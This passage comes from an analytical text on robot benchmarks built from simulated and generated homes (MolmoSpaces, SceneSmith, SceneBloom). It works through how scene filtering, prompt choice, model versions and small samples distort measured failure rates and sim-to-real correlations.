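Physical trials cannot match this variety. Real kitchens differ in layout, lighting and clutter, and people phrase the same request in many ways. A laboratory might test a robot in five or ten kitchens, at great expense, and another laboratory would struggle to reproduce the conditions. Many older simulated benchmarks don't help much either, because they test short skills in a single scene, and the best policies already get nearly full marks on several of them. According to *MolmoSpaces*, simulation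 lets researchers measure performance "across the full distribution of environments a robot might encounter". In its launch announcement, Ai2 (2026) contrasts many unique scenarios with the tightly controlled settings of earlier tests.

A simulator also lets researchers change one thing and keep everything else the same, across a thousand scenes. The team did this with π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It picks up the right object in 28 percent of trials. Covering the camera on its wrist reduces that to 2 percent, and covering the other camera reduces it to 20 percent. Halving or doubling the light makes almost no difference.

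An older policy, π0, was very sensitive to wording. It succeeded in 14 percent of trials when the instruction used "pick" and 29 percent when it used "put", a verb about 150 times as common in its training data. Finding this with real robots would have taken thousands of trials, with someone putting every object back in exactly the same place each time.

This is a strong case for using simulation to find weaknesses, but a much weaker one for trusting the absolute failure rate. As with ProcTHOR's 100 billion layouts, variety does not guarantee that the scenes match the mix found in real homes. The published rates also come from far fewer than 230,000 scenes. The pick test has 1,000 trials, and the navigation test has 2,000 trials in 679 houses.

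### From a generated scene to a test trial

Several steps separate the scene generators from the reported rates. Write $t$ for a trial, meaning a scene, a starting position and an instruction. Let $c(t)$ be its probability after the team has cleaned up the scenes, $s(t)$ equal 1 if the task is solvable and 0 if it isn't, and $w(t)$ be a factor that makes some trials more common for the sake of variety. The benchmark's distribution is then roughly

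$$b(t) = \frac{c(t)\,s(t)\,w(t)}{\sum_{t'} c(t')\,s(t')\,w(t')}$$

The reported failure rate is an average over $b$, which can differ a lot from the distribution the generator started with.

**Removing unstable and overlapping objects.** The artists and programs that made these scenes did not design them for realistic physics. The team lets each scene settle for about 20 simulated seconds, then removes any object that keeps jittering. If a loose object overlaps a fixed one, the team removes the loose one, and if two loose objects overlap, it removes the smaller one. It also pushes objects upward and removes any that are stuck inside something else.

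Most of these objects are probably placement errors, and leaving them in would cause failures that could never happen in a home. But tightly packed objects are more likely to overlap, so removing them may thin out full shelves and piles of dishes more than tidy tables. A robot that knocks over a pile when it pulls out one plate would then look safer than it is.

MolmoSpaces checks that each door and drawer can open by applying a force to its hinge or slide. If the door or drawer can't move through at least 70 percent of its range, MolmoSpaces deletes any loose objects in the way. This leaves few blocked doors and drawers in the benchmark. In a real home, someone may well leave a bin in front of a cupboard, and a robot that pulls the door into the bin or gives up would fail.

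The share of scenes that pass this test is 97.4 percent in MSProc and 93.7 percent in MSProcObja, but only 65.2 percent in MSMultiType. The team inspected the failures and found that most came from the shapes and positions of objects rather than from the physics. Some may resemble obstructions in a real flat, and others may result from how the program placed objects, such as a fridge against a wall.

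**Objects that bend are left out.** The team also checked that a simulated gripper could grasp the objects meant for handling. All of these objects are rigid or made of rigid parts joined by hinges or slides. *MolmoB0T* (2026), which describes policies trained in these scenes, lists objects that change shape as a remaining difficulty for the simulation. A sock or charging cable can therefore appear only as a stiff model, so a robot cannot get tangled in it.

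The rule-generated houses have passed ProcTHOR's validator, which rejects any house with a blocked room, so the benchmark leaves out blocked rooms as well as blocked cupboards.

MolmoSpaces selects trials to include as many kinds of objects and scenes as possible. The pick test has 18 kinds of object, with 55 or 56 trials each, so rare objects count as much as common ones. This is sensible if the aim is to find out which objects a policy can't pick up, but a robot in a household would be asked for some objects much more often than others.

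The effect on the overall rate can be large, because π0.5's results range from 0 successes in 56 trials for one kind of object to 48 in 56 for another. If half of a household's requests were for the easiest kind and the rest were spread evenly over the other 17, the policy's success rate would be 55 percent. If half were for the hardest kind instead, it would be 15 percent. The benchmark's 28 percent is correct for a household that asks for all 18 equally often. Since the counts for each kind are public, anyone who knows how often a household asks for each kind could recalculate the rate without running another trial.

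MolmoSpaces includes only trials that the robot can complete from its starting position. Like ProcTHOR's validator, this filter is better suited to ranking policies than to measuring their absolute failure rates. If one request in five were impossible for the robot, a policy that failed in 1 percent of solvable trials would fail in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208, or 20.8 percent, of all requests. The test also can't reward a robot for recognizing that it can't do a task and saying so.

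The team filtered the trials using DROID, a Franka robot arm with a standard two-fingered gripper. The February preprint of *MolmoSpaces* acknowledges that the filter may give an advantage to that type of gripper. In the published version, the team tested another policy, CAP, which succeeded in 54 percent of trials with a gripper floating in the air and 55 percent with one attached to an arm. An arm's limited reach would normally cause some failures, but the filter had already removed the trials that were out of reach.

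Every scene set has tests for most tasks, but the team recommends one set per task so that researchers can compare results. It recommends MSCrafted for opening and closing things, because that set's kitchens have many drawers and cabinets. It recommends MSProc for opening doors and MSProcObja for most other handling tasks. The headline rate for opening drawers and fridges therefore covers at most 120 rooms, 30 of them kitchens.

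### What counts as success

A pick succeeds if the robot grasps the right object and lifts it one centimetre. The definition doesn't cover other objects, so a robot that knocks a glass off the table while reaching for the mug can still pass. Under Hickok's one-inch rule, that would be a failure. Opening a fridge by 15 percent also counts as success, though that may not be enough to take out the milk.

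Timing matters too. The benchmark normally stops a trial at the first moment of success. When the team let the three π policies continue for the full time, some of them put the object down or dropped it again:

| Policy | Success in 1,000 pick trials, stopping at success | If the object must still be up at the end |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 14.4% ± 2.2 | 10% |
| π0-FAST | 19.5% ± 2.5 | 12% |
| π0.5 | 27.9% ± 2.8 | 18% |
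| CAP | 54.4% ± 3.1 | |

The margins are 95 percent intervals calculated from the number of successes. CAP is a small policy trained for a single skill, and it uses a larger AI model to mark where the gripper should touch the object. Three other versions of CAP scored between 12.5 and 43.1 percent.

These margins of two or three points cover only chance variation among the benchmark's own trials. A different version of the test can change the result by much more. *MolmoB0T* reports 18.1 percent (± 2.4) for π0.5 in a pick test with a few kinds of ProcTHOR object, and 6.4 percent (± 1.5) in one with a wide range of Objaverse objects. The documentation in Ai2's *MolmoBot Benchmarks* lists several pick tests with different houses, cameras and rendering software, some of them dated only weeks apart, so a "MolmoSpaces" score means little without the version.

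The team also tested two navigation policies, RING and DualVLN. RING had an advantage because it was trained on scenes similar to MSProc and instructions similar to the benchmark's. DualVLN had learned from detailed route descriptions, whereas the benchmark names only the object to find. Familiarity with the test therefore explains part of the gap between them, as it did for the policies trained in ProcTHOR and HSSD.

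### The comparison with real robots

The main evidence that the benchmark predicts real-world performance is a correlation between policies' success in simulation and their performance in real trials that other researchers had already run. The team plotted this relationship separately for picking, opening and closing, using eight policies: the three π policies, PaliGemma Binning, and four versions of CAP.

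For picking, the abstract reports a correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line. If $x_i$ is policy $i$'s simulated score, $y_i$ its real score, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, then

$$R = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The rank correlation compares only the order. With $d_i$ for the difference between a policy's two ranks and $n$ for the number of policies, it is

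$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If two neighbouring policies out of eight swap places, two of the $d_i$ are 1 and the rest are 0, so $\rho$ = 1 − 12/504 = 0.976. A rank correlation of 0.98 therefore means a single swap. The plot in the published version has 1.00, meaning no swaps at all. Either would be an impressive result for picking, but the other two tasks are less certain:

| Task | Correlation (95% interval) | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
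|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.96 (0.92 to 0.98) | 1.00 (0.93 to 1.00) |
| Open | 0.85 (0.57 to 0.99) | 0.40 (0.20 to 1.00) |
| Close | 0.97 (0.62 to 1.00) | 1.00 (0.20 to 1.00) |

The intervals for opening and closing are wide because those tasks had fewer real trials. For opening, the simulated order might be nearly right or not much better than a guess.

The real pick results include 752 tasks from RoboArena, a network in which researchers test robot policies at their own sites. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes evaluators at seven academic institutions, all using the DROID robot. The network doesn't prescribe tasks or surroundings, so the trials are more varied than those of a single laboratory. But nobody selected the sites to represent homes, and a tabletop at a university probably has less on it than a family's kitchen counter.

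CAP's real-world results come from the project that developed it. *Contact-Anchored Policies* describes running the policies on Stretch, a one-armed wheeled robot, from ten starting positions. The correlation therefore mixes results from different experiments, and four of its eight points are versions of CAP. If, as seems likely, the weaker versions are early stages of CAP's training, almost any reasonable test would rank them correctly. The comparison would be more convincing with eight unrelated policies, all tested in the same real places.

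RoboArena's real-world scores also include partial credit for progress on unfinished tasks, so a score of 50 does not necessarily mean the robot succeeded half the time. This matters little for ranking policies, but the scores cannot be used to check the absolute failure rates in MolmoSpaces.

The team built MSTwin, the copy of its kitchen, to compare simulated and real results under tightly controlled conditions, but the published correlations don't use it. Even if they did, a single kitchen couldn't test the mix of homes.

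### A perfect correlation with the wrong failure rate

Neither correlation changes if every real failure rate is ten times higher. In the formula for $R$, multiplying all the $y_i$ by ten multiplies the top and the bottom by ten, and the ranks stay as they were. Here are four invented policies, tested in a benchmark and in two populations of homes:

| Policy | Failure rate in the benchmark | In cluttered homes | In tidy homes |
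|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 0.2% |
| B | 3% | 30% | 0.3% |
| C | 5% | 50% | 0.5% |
| D | 9% | 90% | 0.9% |

The benchmark's results have a correlation of exactly 1 with those from both populations, and the policies rank in the same order. However, its failure rates are ten times too low for the cluttered homes and ten times too high for the tidy ones. A is the best policy in either case, but buyers can't tell from the benchmark or the correlation whether it will fail once in five attempts or once in five hundred.

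With enough real results, a tester could fit a line through the points and use it to convert simulated scores into real ones. The line would apply only to places like those where the real trials took place. It would also be too imprecise for reliable robots. A correlation of 0.96 leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{1-0.96^2}$ = 0.28 times the spread of the real scores. If that spread is 20 points (an invented figure), the error is about 5.6 points. This is acceptable for a policy that fails half the time, but useless for telling a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. None of the policies in the pick table fails in fewer than 45 percent of trials, so the comparison has no data at all about rare failures. (Researchers can also combine simulated and real trials more directly, which comes up again with housing surveys and home inspections.)

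Actual success rates are available in *MolmoB0T*, whose team ran 120 pick-and-place trials per policy in four real environments at two institutions. The table compares them with a simulated test of putting objects into containers:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.7% ± 2.1 | 39.2% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 44.7% ± 3.1 | 46.5% |
| MolmoBot | 66.4% ± 2.9 | 79.2% |

The models rank in the same order in simulation and in reality, but their failure rates differ widely between the two. π0.5 fails in 88 percent of the simulated trials and 61 percent of the real ones. The gap between it and MolmoBot-Pi0 is 33 percentage points in simulation and 7 in reality. With 120 trials each, the 7-point gap in reality could easily be due to chance.

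This simulation understates how well every policy performs, whereas Hickok's overstated it. This is probably partly because π0.5 learned from real camera images and had not been trained in the simulator. After some further training on simulated data, its success rate in simulation rose from 11.7 to 43.5 percent. The two MolmoBot policies were trained on simulated data from the start, though in different houses. The benchmark therefore measures how well a policy performs on simulated images as well as how well it handles objects.

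### Which rankings the evidence supports

The evidence supports using the benchmark to rank policies for picking things up, provided the policies differ clearly in ability and the robots and settings are like those in the real trials. This helps a developer who has dozens of versions to compare but can test only a few on a real arm. The evidence doesn't support ranking policies this way for opening drawers, where the rank correlation is weak, or in homes much more cluttered than the real test sites.

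The ranking also depends on the object. CAP succeeds more often than π0.5 overall, at 54 percent versus 28 percent, but π0.5 does better on 3 of the 18 kinds of object. According to *MolmoSpaces*, π0.5 tends to grasp from above, which suits mugs and bowls, while CAP tends to grasp from the side, which suits bottles and apples. A household that mainly wants help clearing away bowls might therefore be better off with π0.5.

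Small improvements to one policy are harder to rank in simulation than different policies. The *MolmoB0T* team trained versions of one policy on between 10 and 100 kinds of object, with the same number of demonstrations. More kinds improved results in simulation, but real performance soon stopped improving. Each real result comes from only 30 attempts, with six objects in one workroom, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. A developer who relied on the simulated scores would still have kept adding kinds of object without evidence that this helped the real robot.

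## SceneSmith: homes written by language-model agents

In *SceneSmith*, language models make most of the decisions that ProcTHOR leaves to hand-written tables and Infinigen Indoors leaves to an optimizer. A user types a description, such as "A bedroom with a bed and a wardrobe", and the program returns a furnished room or house that is ready for a physics simulator. The team, from MIT and Toyota Research Institute, writes that its samples "should reflect real-world indoor scene distributions". It tested the scenes against the user's prompt, the laws of physics and other generators, but not against real rooms.

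### From a sentence to a furnished home

SceneSmith works in five stages: floor plan, furniture, wall items, ceiling items and small objects. Three agents run each stage, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which can read images as well as text. The designer adds and moves things by calling software tools. The critic looks at the result and scores it from 0 to 10 on criteria such as realism and fidelity to the prompt. The orchestrator then accepts the design, asks for changes, or goes back to an earlier version if the scores have dropped.

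For a whole house, the layout designer lists the rooms, their sizes and which must be adjacent, and writes a separate prompt for each. A search algorithm then fits the rooms together, favoring compact plans. The designer adds doors and windows, and a check reports any room that is unreachable from outside.

A new set of agents furnishes each room. In the bedroom example, they add a bed, a wardrobe and other items GPT-5.2 associates with bedrooms. The furniture critic also scores whether a robot of a chosen size could reach the whole floor. After the wall and ceiling items are in place, another model call selects the surfaces that should hold small objects and writes a prompt for each one, with notes such as "minimalist" or "cluttered". The designer can stack plates, fill a bowl with fruit or drop a random pile of things. Piles can go on the floor, so SceneSmith, unlike ProcTHOR, can produce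 a bedroom with toys or laundry underfoot.

Because different agents work on each room, a messy kitchen does not make a messy bedroom more likely unless the prompts for both rooms specify mess. ProcTHOR handles this better because it draws one tidiness setting per house.

For most objects, an image model draws a picture and other software turns it into a 3D shape. Objects with working doors or drawers come from a fixed library, which doesn't always have the right object. In one scene, the prompt included a mini fridge but the program supplied a storage cabinet, so any robot sent to the fridge in that room would fail regardless of its ability.

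The agents don't have to get the physics exactly right. After the furniture stage and again after the small objects, the program separates anything that overlaps. With $p_i^0$ for the position the agents gave object $i$, and $d(i,j)$ for the gap between objects $i$ and $j$, it looks for new positions $p_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \lVert p_i - p_i^0 \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(i,j) \ge 0.01 \text{ mm for every pair}$$

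If two mugs overlap by 2 centimetres, each moves 1 centimetre, because moving only one by 2 centimetres would double the sum of the squared distances. The program then switches on gravity and lets everything settle. It deletes furniture that tips over and small objects that fall off their surface. This probably leaves fewer precarious piles, as the clean-up in MolmoSpaces does.

SceneSmith reports that its agents tend to use round numbers, such as placing an object exactly a metre from the wall or turning it exactly 90 degrees. To hide this, the program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres and 1 degree for furniture, and 1 centimetre and 3 degrees for small objects. If the prompt contains a word like "showroom", it adds almost none. These values are set by hand, like ProcTHOR's clutter settings. The noise makes a room look less mechanical, but it is too small to make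 the room much messier or leave a chair in the hallway.

### Fuller rooms than other generators make

The team compared SceneSmith with five earlier systems that also use language models:

| Average per room | SceneSmith | Earlier systems |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 71.1 | 11 to 23 |
| Objects that stay put under gravity | 95.6% | 8% to 61% |
| Objects overlapping something by over 1 mm | 1.2% | 3% to 29% |

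An object counts as stable if it moves less than a centimetre and turns less than about 6 degrees in a five-second simulation. Stability matters for testing because a glass that falls before the robot has moved can look like the robot's fault. Whole houses are less stable, with 79.8 percent of objects meeting this standard, so roughly 40 of the 214 objects in the average house shift on their own.

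The average of 71.1 objects covers many kinds of room, so it doesn't describe a typical bedroom. Of the 179 room prompts, 94 are mostly for bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. Another 50 are for places such as pet stores and wine cellars, 25 ask for large numbers of objects ("A bookstore with at least 50 books"), and 10 have a theme such as Star Wars. The published margin of ±13.0 implies a standard deviation of about 88 objects, which is larger than the average, so a minority of very full rooms must raise the average.

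In the preference study, 205 people made 3,051 comparisons between a SceneSmith room and one from an earlier system. They judged SceneSmith's room more realistic in 92.2 percent of comparisons and more faithful to the prompt in 91.5 percent. This is good evidence that SceneSmith improves on the earlier systems, but none of the comparisons included a real room.

The same study also shows that such judgements depend little on clutter. Without the critic, SceneSmith puts 54.0 objects in a room instead of 71.1, yet people preferred the full version's realism in only 51.8 percent of comparisons, about what chance would give. A difference of 17 objects per room could easily change how often a robot knocks something over.

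### Prompts and model versions as the base distribution

Write $t$ for a prompt, $w(t)$ for the share of homes made from it, and $m_v(h \mid t)$ for the probability that version $v$ of the models and software turns it into home $h$. SceneSmith's distribution is then

$$g_v(h) = \sum_t w(t)\; m_v(h \mid t)$$

The tester controls $w$ by choosing the prompts. The second factor, $m_v$, is what GPT-5.2 and the image model tend to produce under the team's instructions. For example, nobody has written down how often GPT-5.2 puts laundry on a bedroom floor. That frequency is a by-product of its training, and the only way to find it is to generate many rooms and count.

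Measuring failure rates across many SceneSmith rooms is expensive because each room costs an average of $13.98 to generate. Each also takes 3 hours 26 minutes when 25 are generated at once on eight graphics cards. At that rate, 10,000 rooms would cost about $140,000 and take about eight weeks.

Weighting the random draws, which is possible in principle for Infinigen Indoors, is even less practical for SceneSmith. A tester can read the probability a language model assigns to each piece of text it writes if the model's weights are public, but GPT-5.2's are not. Even if they were, generating one room takes a long series of model calls, with so many random draws that a few runs would dominate the weighted total.

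Only the shares of each kind of prompt are easy to correct. If half the test homes come from prompts that ask for clutter, but 60% of customers' homes are cluttered, the test homes from those prompts get a weight of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 and the others get 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This works only if the homes that the model writes for "cluttered" resemble real cluttered homes, because weighting doesn't change what the model puts in them.

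Replacing the model changes $m_v$ even if every prompt stays the same. The SceneSmith team tried this on the two strongest earlier systems, HSM and Holodeck, by swapping their original language models for GPT-5.2:

| | Objects per room | Overlapping objects | Objects that stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM, original model | 22.7 | 20.6% | 45.2% |
| HSM, GPT-5.2 | 31.2 | 31.8% | 36.7% |
| Holodeck, original model | 23.0 | 12.3% | 31.9% |
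| Holodeck, GPT-5.2 | 27.6 | 10.8% | 27.4% |

HSM's rooms gained 37 percent more objects. If a policy had a 0.1 percent chance of knocking over each object, as in the earlier example, its failure rate would rise from 2.2 to 3.1 percent on the same prompts.

Such replacements are already common. In *SceneDesigner3D*, Yeshwanth and Dai (2026) use SAGE-10k, a collection of generated scenes, both in its original form and in a version remade with Claude Opus 5.5, which they call improved. A failure rate measured in generated homes should therefore be reported with the model versions and prompts, and ideally the scene files. Saved scenes stay the same when a company retires a model, though nobody can then generate new ones from the same distribution.

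### Variety within a prompt and between prompts

The SceneSmith team made one scene per prompt in its main evaluation, so those results cannot show how much two homes from the same prompt differ. *EnvDreamer* (2026), which describes another generator that accepts text prompts, has figures for 16 homes from each of ten prompts. Five of the ten are:

| Prompt | Rooms | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny home | 2.6 ± 0.6 | 19 ± 5 |
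| Two-bedroom student apartment | 4.4 ± 1.3 | 29 ± 8 |
| Three-bedroom family home | 7.1 ± 1.9 | 46 ± 12 |
| Luxury penthouse | 7.9 ± 2.2 | 64 ± 15 |
| Four-bedroom traditional house | 8.6 ± 1.8 | 69 ± 11 |

The generator produces different homes from the same prompt. If the ± figures are standard deviations, about three quarters of the variance in object counts across all ten prompts comes from the choice of prompt, and the rest comes from differences between repeated runs. The choice of prompts therefore largely determines how full the homes are. A test that used the luxury penthouse as often as the student apartment would have many more objects per home than most cities do.

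Language models can vary the number of objects in a room while still arranging them in stereotyped ways. In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, Miura (2026) compared rooms written by two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with 880 bathrooms, bedrooms, offices and living rooms from ScanNet, a collection of scans of real rooms. Each model wrote 200 layouts per room type for each of three prompts. The kinds of object and the room sizes changed with the room type, as they do in real rooms, but the coordinates reflected patterns in how people write coordinates rather than the geometry that should determine them.

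Placement was less realistic. Miura counted the share of objects within 15 centimetres of a wall and subtracted the share that random placement would give, because a big sofa in a small room is near a wall wherever it stands. In real rooms this difference depends on the room type, but the models' rooms did not follow the same pattern. It also depended heavily on how Miura worded the request. For living rooms:

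| Living rooms | Share near a wall, compared with random placement |
|---|---|
| Real (ScanNet) | 16 points lower |
| Qwen, asked for the whole layout | 12 points lower |
| Qwen, asked to walk through the room and list objects | 26 points lower |
| Qwen, asked to walk along the walls and list objects | 19 points higher |

The first prompt gives a fairly realistic average for this room type, and the third moves the furniture to the edges. A robot could cross the middle of the room much more easily in the third set, although the model and room type are the same.

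Miura also tested whether the generated layouts would help a robot guess where to look for an object. The layouts helped, but much less than layouts of real rooms did. They reduced the area the robot had to search by 10 to 32 percent as much as the real layouts did. When both sets of positions were smoothed, which makes the guesses less specific, the figure was 29 to 58 percent.

These results may not carry over to SceneSmith. Miura's models are smaller and wrote coordinates directly, without SceneSmith's critic, renderings or tools for pushing a wardrobe against a wall. These additions should prevent many bad placements, but they could also make rooms more alike, because the same critic scores every room on the same criteria.

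Producing varied layouts takes deliberate effort. Yeshwanth and Dai rearrange the furniture in existing scenes, including SceneSmith's. To avoid producing the same layout repeatedly, their program starts from eight different design ideas, develops candidates in four separate groups and keeps an archive of layouts with the largest objects in different places. Their scoring also rewards clear walking paths and floors free of small objects. These are good goals for interior design, but a robot tested in the highest-scoring rooms would meet less mess than one tested in a family's living room.

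### Sixteen successes against twelve

SceneSmith also tested a robot, an arm on a mobile base, in its scenes. For each of four tasks, a language model wrote prompts for 25 scenes, making sure that the necessary objects were there and that the task was not already done. The robot's policy relied on conventional motion planning and received the 3D outline of each candidate object, so it didn't have to find the object in a camera image. For comparison, the paper included a worse version of the policy that could jerk the gripper and carry objects closer to obstacles.

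| Task | Standard policy | Degraded policy |
|---|---|---|
| Move a fruit from a bowl to a plate | 3 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Move a coke can from a shelf to a table | 6 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Move a cup from the floor to the sink | 4 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Bring a water bottle from the kitchen to the living room | 3 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Total | 16 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

The team takes this gap as proof that the test works, but chance could easily have produced it. If the two sets of 100 rollouts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

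$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{100} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100}} = 0.049$$

The difference is then 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of 9.6 points. The standard policy could be anywhere from 6 points worse to 14 points better.

Both policies ran in the same 100 scenes, however, so a paired analysis is possible and could be more precise. Scenes where both succeeded or both failed drop out, because they don't help tell the policies apart. Let $b$ be the number of scenes where only the standard policy succeeded and $c$ the number where only the degraded one did. The difference is $(b-c)/n$, with standard error

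$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The totals give $b - c = 4$ but don't determine $b$ and $c$ separately. If the degraded policy succeeded only in scenes where the standard one also succeeded, then $b = 4$ and $c = 0$, and the margin shrinks to about 3.8 points. If the two never succeeded in the same scene, then $b = 16$ and $c = 12$, and the margin is about 10.3 points, slightly wider than the unpaired figure.

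Even the favourable case is weak evidence. If the policies were equally good, each of those four scenes would be equally likely to favour either one, and all four would favour the same policy with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5 percent. Getting that probability below 5 percent would take six scenes out of six favouring the same policy. With unpaired runs, a tester would need about 1,200 scenes per policy for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 16 and 12 percent. At the average price of a room, 1,200 scenes cost about $17,000.

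The automatic judging is much better supported. Another language-model agent judged whether each task was complete from object positions and images. The team labelled 100 scenes by hand at three points: before the rollout, after the standard policy and after the degraded policy. The agent agreed with 299 of the 300 labels (99.7 percent). In the one disagreement, a fruit had landed on the edge of a plate.

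That percentage is weak evidence on its own, because only about 28 of the 300 states were successes, and a judge that always answered "not done" would have scored about 90 percent. But the agent also recognized nearly all of the successes, so it is accurate enough to evaluate policies that fail this often. It may not be accurate enough for a reliable robot. A judge that wrongly failed one in 300 completed tasks would give a perfect robot a failure rate of 0.33 percent, an error large enough to hide a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

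Accurate judging also doesn't make the homes representative. Suppose the language model usually puts the fruit bowl in the middle of a clear table, while customers' tables are covered in post and homework. Even if the judge got every rollout right, the failure rate would be wrong for those customers. The 100 scenes also come only from homes where the task makes sense, and the four tasks count equally. An error bar on the 84 percent failure rate (about 7 points either way) covers only random variation from sampling scenes within that set-up.

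### Homes that never get finished

A generator can also change the mix of homes by failing to finish some of them. SceneSmith kept all 210 of its evaluation scenes, so its evaluation doesn't have this problem. Other results suggest that generation failures can be common.

In *RoboHome* (November 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared their own generator with three others. They ran each system three times on each of 20 real floor plans with matching descriptions, for 60 attempts each. An attempt counted if the program took no more than 90 minutes to save a home that a simulator could load.

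| Generator | Homes saved from 60 attempts |
|---|---|
| RoboHome | 55 |
| Holodeck | 38 |
| EmbodiedGen V2 | 29 |
| SceneSmith | 0 |

The comparison comes from a competitor, and the zero probably reflects the time limit more than any inability to make homes. In the SceneSmith team's own runs, the fastest single room took 1 hour 17 minutes, although running 25 scenes at once may have slowed it down. Zhang and colleagues asked for whole homes. They also ran SceneSmith with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran the other systems on different hardware from their own.

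Still, every tester has a limit on time or money, and the homes that exceed it are probably not a random sample. Suppose a tester tries to generate 50 small flats and 50 large houses, and the generator finishes 90 percent of the flats but only 30 percent of the houses within the limit. The test then contains 45 flats and 15 houses, so houses make up a quarter of it instead of half. If a policy fails in 10 percent of rollouts in flats and 30 percent in houses, the measured failure rate is 15 percent instead of the 20 percent it would be with equal numbers.

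Quality scores cover only the homes that pass the checks, so they don't show how many attempts fail. When Zhang and colleagues removed one planning step from RoboHome, the share of attempts that passed every check fell from 95 to 40 percent, but the saved homes scored almost as well as before. They had already filtered the floor plans too, keeping 44,036 of 80,788 for their own collection of homes after converting them into building shells.

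Validity checks can remove even more. In a test reported in *OptiScene* (2025), each system generated 50 layouts per room type, and a layout counted as valid if it had no collisions or major structural faults. Only 20 to 40 percent of the layouts from LLplace, an earlier language-model method, were valid. Crowded rooms have more objects that can collide, so a tester who kept only the valid layouts would probably end up with emptier rooms, on average, than the model generated.

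A tester who keeps a record of failed attempts can correct part of this. In the example with flats and houses, the tester knows what each failed attempt was supposed to be, so giving each surviving house a weight of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 and each surviving flat a weight of 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 restores the 20 percent. This works only if the surviving houses are like the lost ones. If the generator loses mainly cluttered houses, doubling the weight of the tidy ones won't correct for the missing clutter.

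## SceneBloom: testing generated rooms against real rooms

*SceneBloom* (October 2026) compares generated rooms with real ones, which the SceneSmith team did not do. It describes another generator built from language and image models, and measures how much the generator's furniture layouts differ from those in two collections of real interiors.

The generator, from New York University and the University of California, San Diego, starts with a short prompt such as "a bedroom". A model that reads both text and images divides the room into zones, such as a sleeping area and a desk area, and lists the furniture for each. An image generator then draws each zone, and other software estimates each piece's 3D position from the drawings. These estimates are rough, so furniture may overlap or face the wrong way. A final program separates overlapping pieces and restores relations visible in the drawings,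 such as a chair facing its desk.

SceneBloom generates a room in 2.7 minutes, compared with hours for SceneSmith, and the language model costs less than a cent per room. The team found no collisions in 50 test rooms. SceneBloom uses an image generator to arrange the furniture, so its distribution over rooms partly reflects that generator's training images. Furniture is probably in its proper place more often in published pictures of living rooms than in the average home.

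### Turning two sets of rooms into one distance

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples come from the same distribution. Comparing averages is not enough. If half of all real dining rooms have two chairs and half have six, and a generator always places four, the averages agree but no generated room matches a real one.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) proposed a more general measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. A smooth function of a room's features can assign each room a score. MMD is the largest gap that any such function can produce between the average score of the generated rooms and that of the real ones. The definition limits the size of the function, because otherwise multiplying all scores by a thousand would inflate the gap.

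Nobody has to search through the functions, because a kernel gives the answer directly. A kernel is a formula for how similar two rooms are. The SceneBloom team uses

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the lists of numbers describing the two rooms. Identical rooms have a similarity of 1, which falls towards 0 as the rooms become more different. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. The estimate of the squared MMD combines three average similarities:

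$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \bar k_{GG} + \bar k_{RR} - 2\,\bar k_{GR}$$

Here $\bar k_{GG}$ is the average of $k$ over all pairs of different generated rooms, $\bar k_{RR}$ is the average over all pairs of different real rooms, and $\bar k_{GR}$ is the average over all pairs with one room from each set. KID, which the HSSD team applied to images, uses the same arithmetic with a different kernel.

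Suppose the only feature is the number of chairs and $\sigma$ is 2. Two generated dining rooms have 5 and 6 chairs, and two real ones have 2 and 3.

| Pairs | Differences in chairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Generated with generated | 1 | 0.882 |
| Real with real | 1 | 0.882 |
| Generated with real | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0.348 |

The squared MMD is 0.882 + 0.882 − 2 × 0.348 = 1.07. If the generated rooms also had 2 and 3 chairs, the average similarity between the sets would be 0.941 and the squared MMD would be 0.882 + 0.882 − 2 × 0.941 = −0.12. The estimate can be negative because it excludes each room's similarity to itself. When both sets come from the same distribution, the estimates average to zero over many samples.

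### The features behind the distance

The result depends on which features describe a room. The SceneBloom team builds its features around a central piece of furniture: the bed in a bedroom, with storage and tables around it; the table in a dining room, with chairs; and the table in a living room, with sofas and chairs. For each room, the features record:

- whether the central piece is there, and how many there are of it and of each surrounding kind;
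- how far the surrounding pieces stand from it, using soft bins centred on seven distances from 0 to 4 metres, along with the median distance;
- how the surrounding pieces spread around it;
- in bedrooms and living rooms, the angles between the two surrounding kinds, such as whether the chairs are across the table from the sofa.

Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe the spread. The first is 1 if all the chairs are on the same side of the table and 0 if two chairs face each other across it. The second is 1 for two opposite chairs and 0 for four chairs spaced a quarter turn apart. The other two capture finer patterns. In total, a bedroom or living room gets 38 numbers and a dining room gets 18. The team rescales each number by its average and variation across the real rooms, and sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between real rooms.

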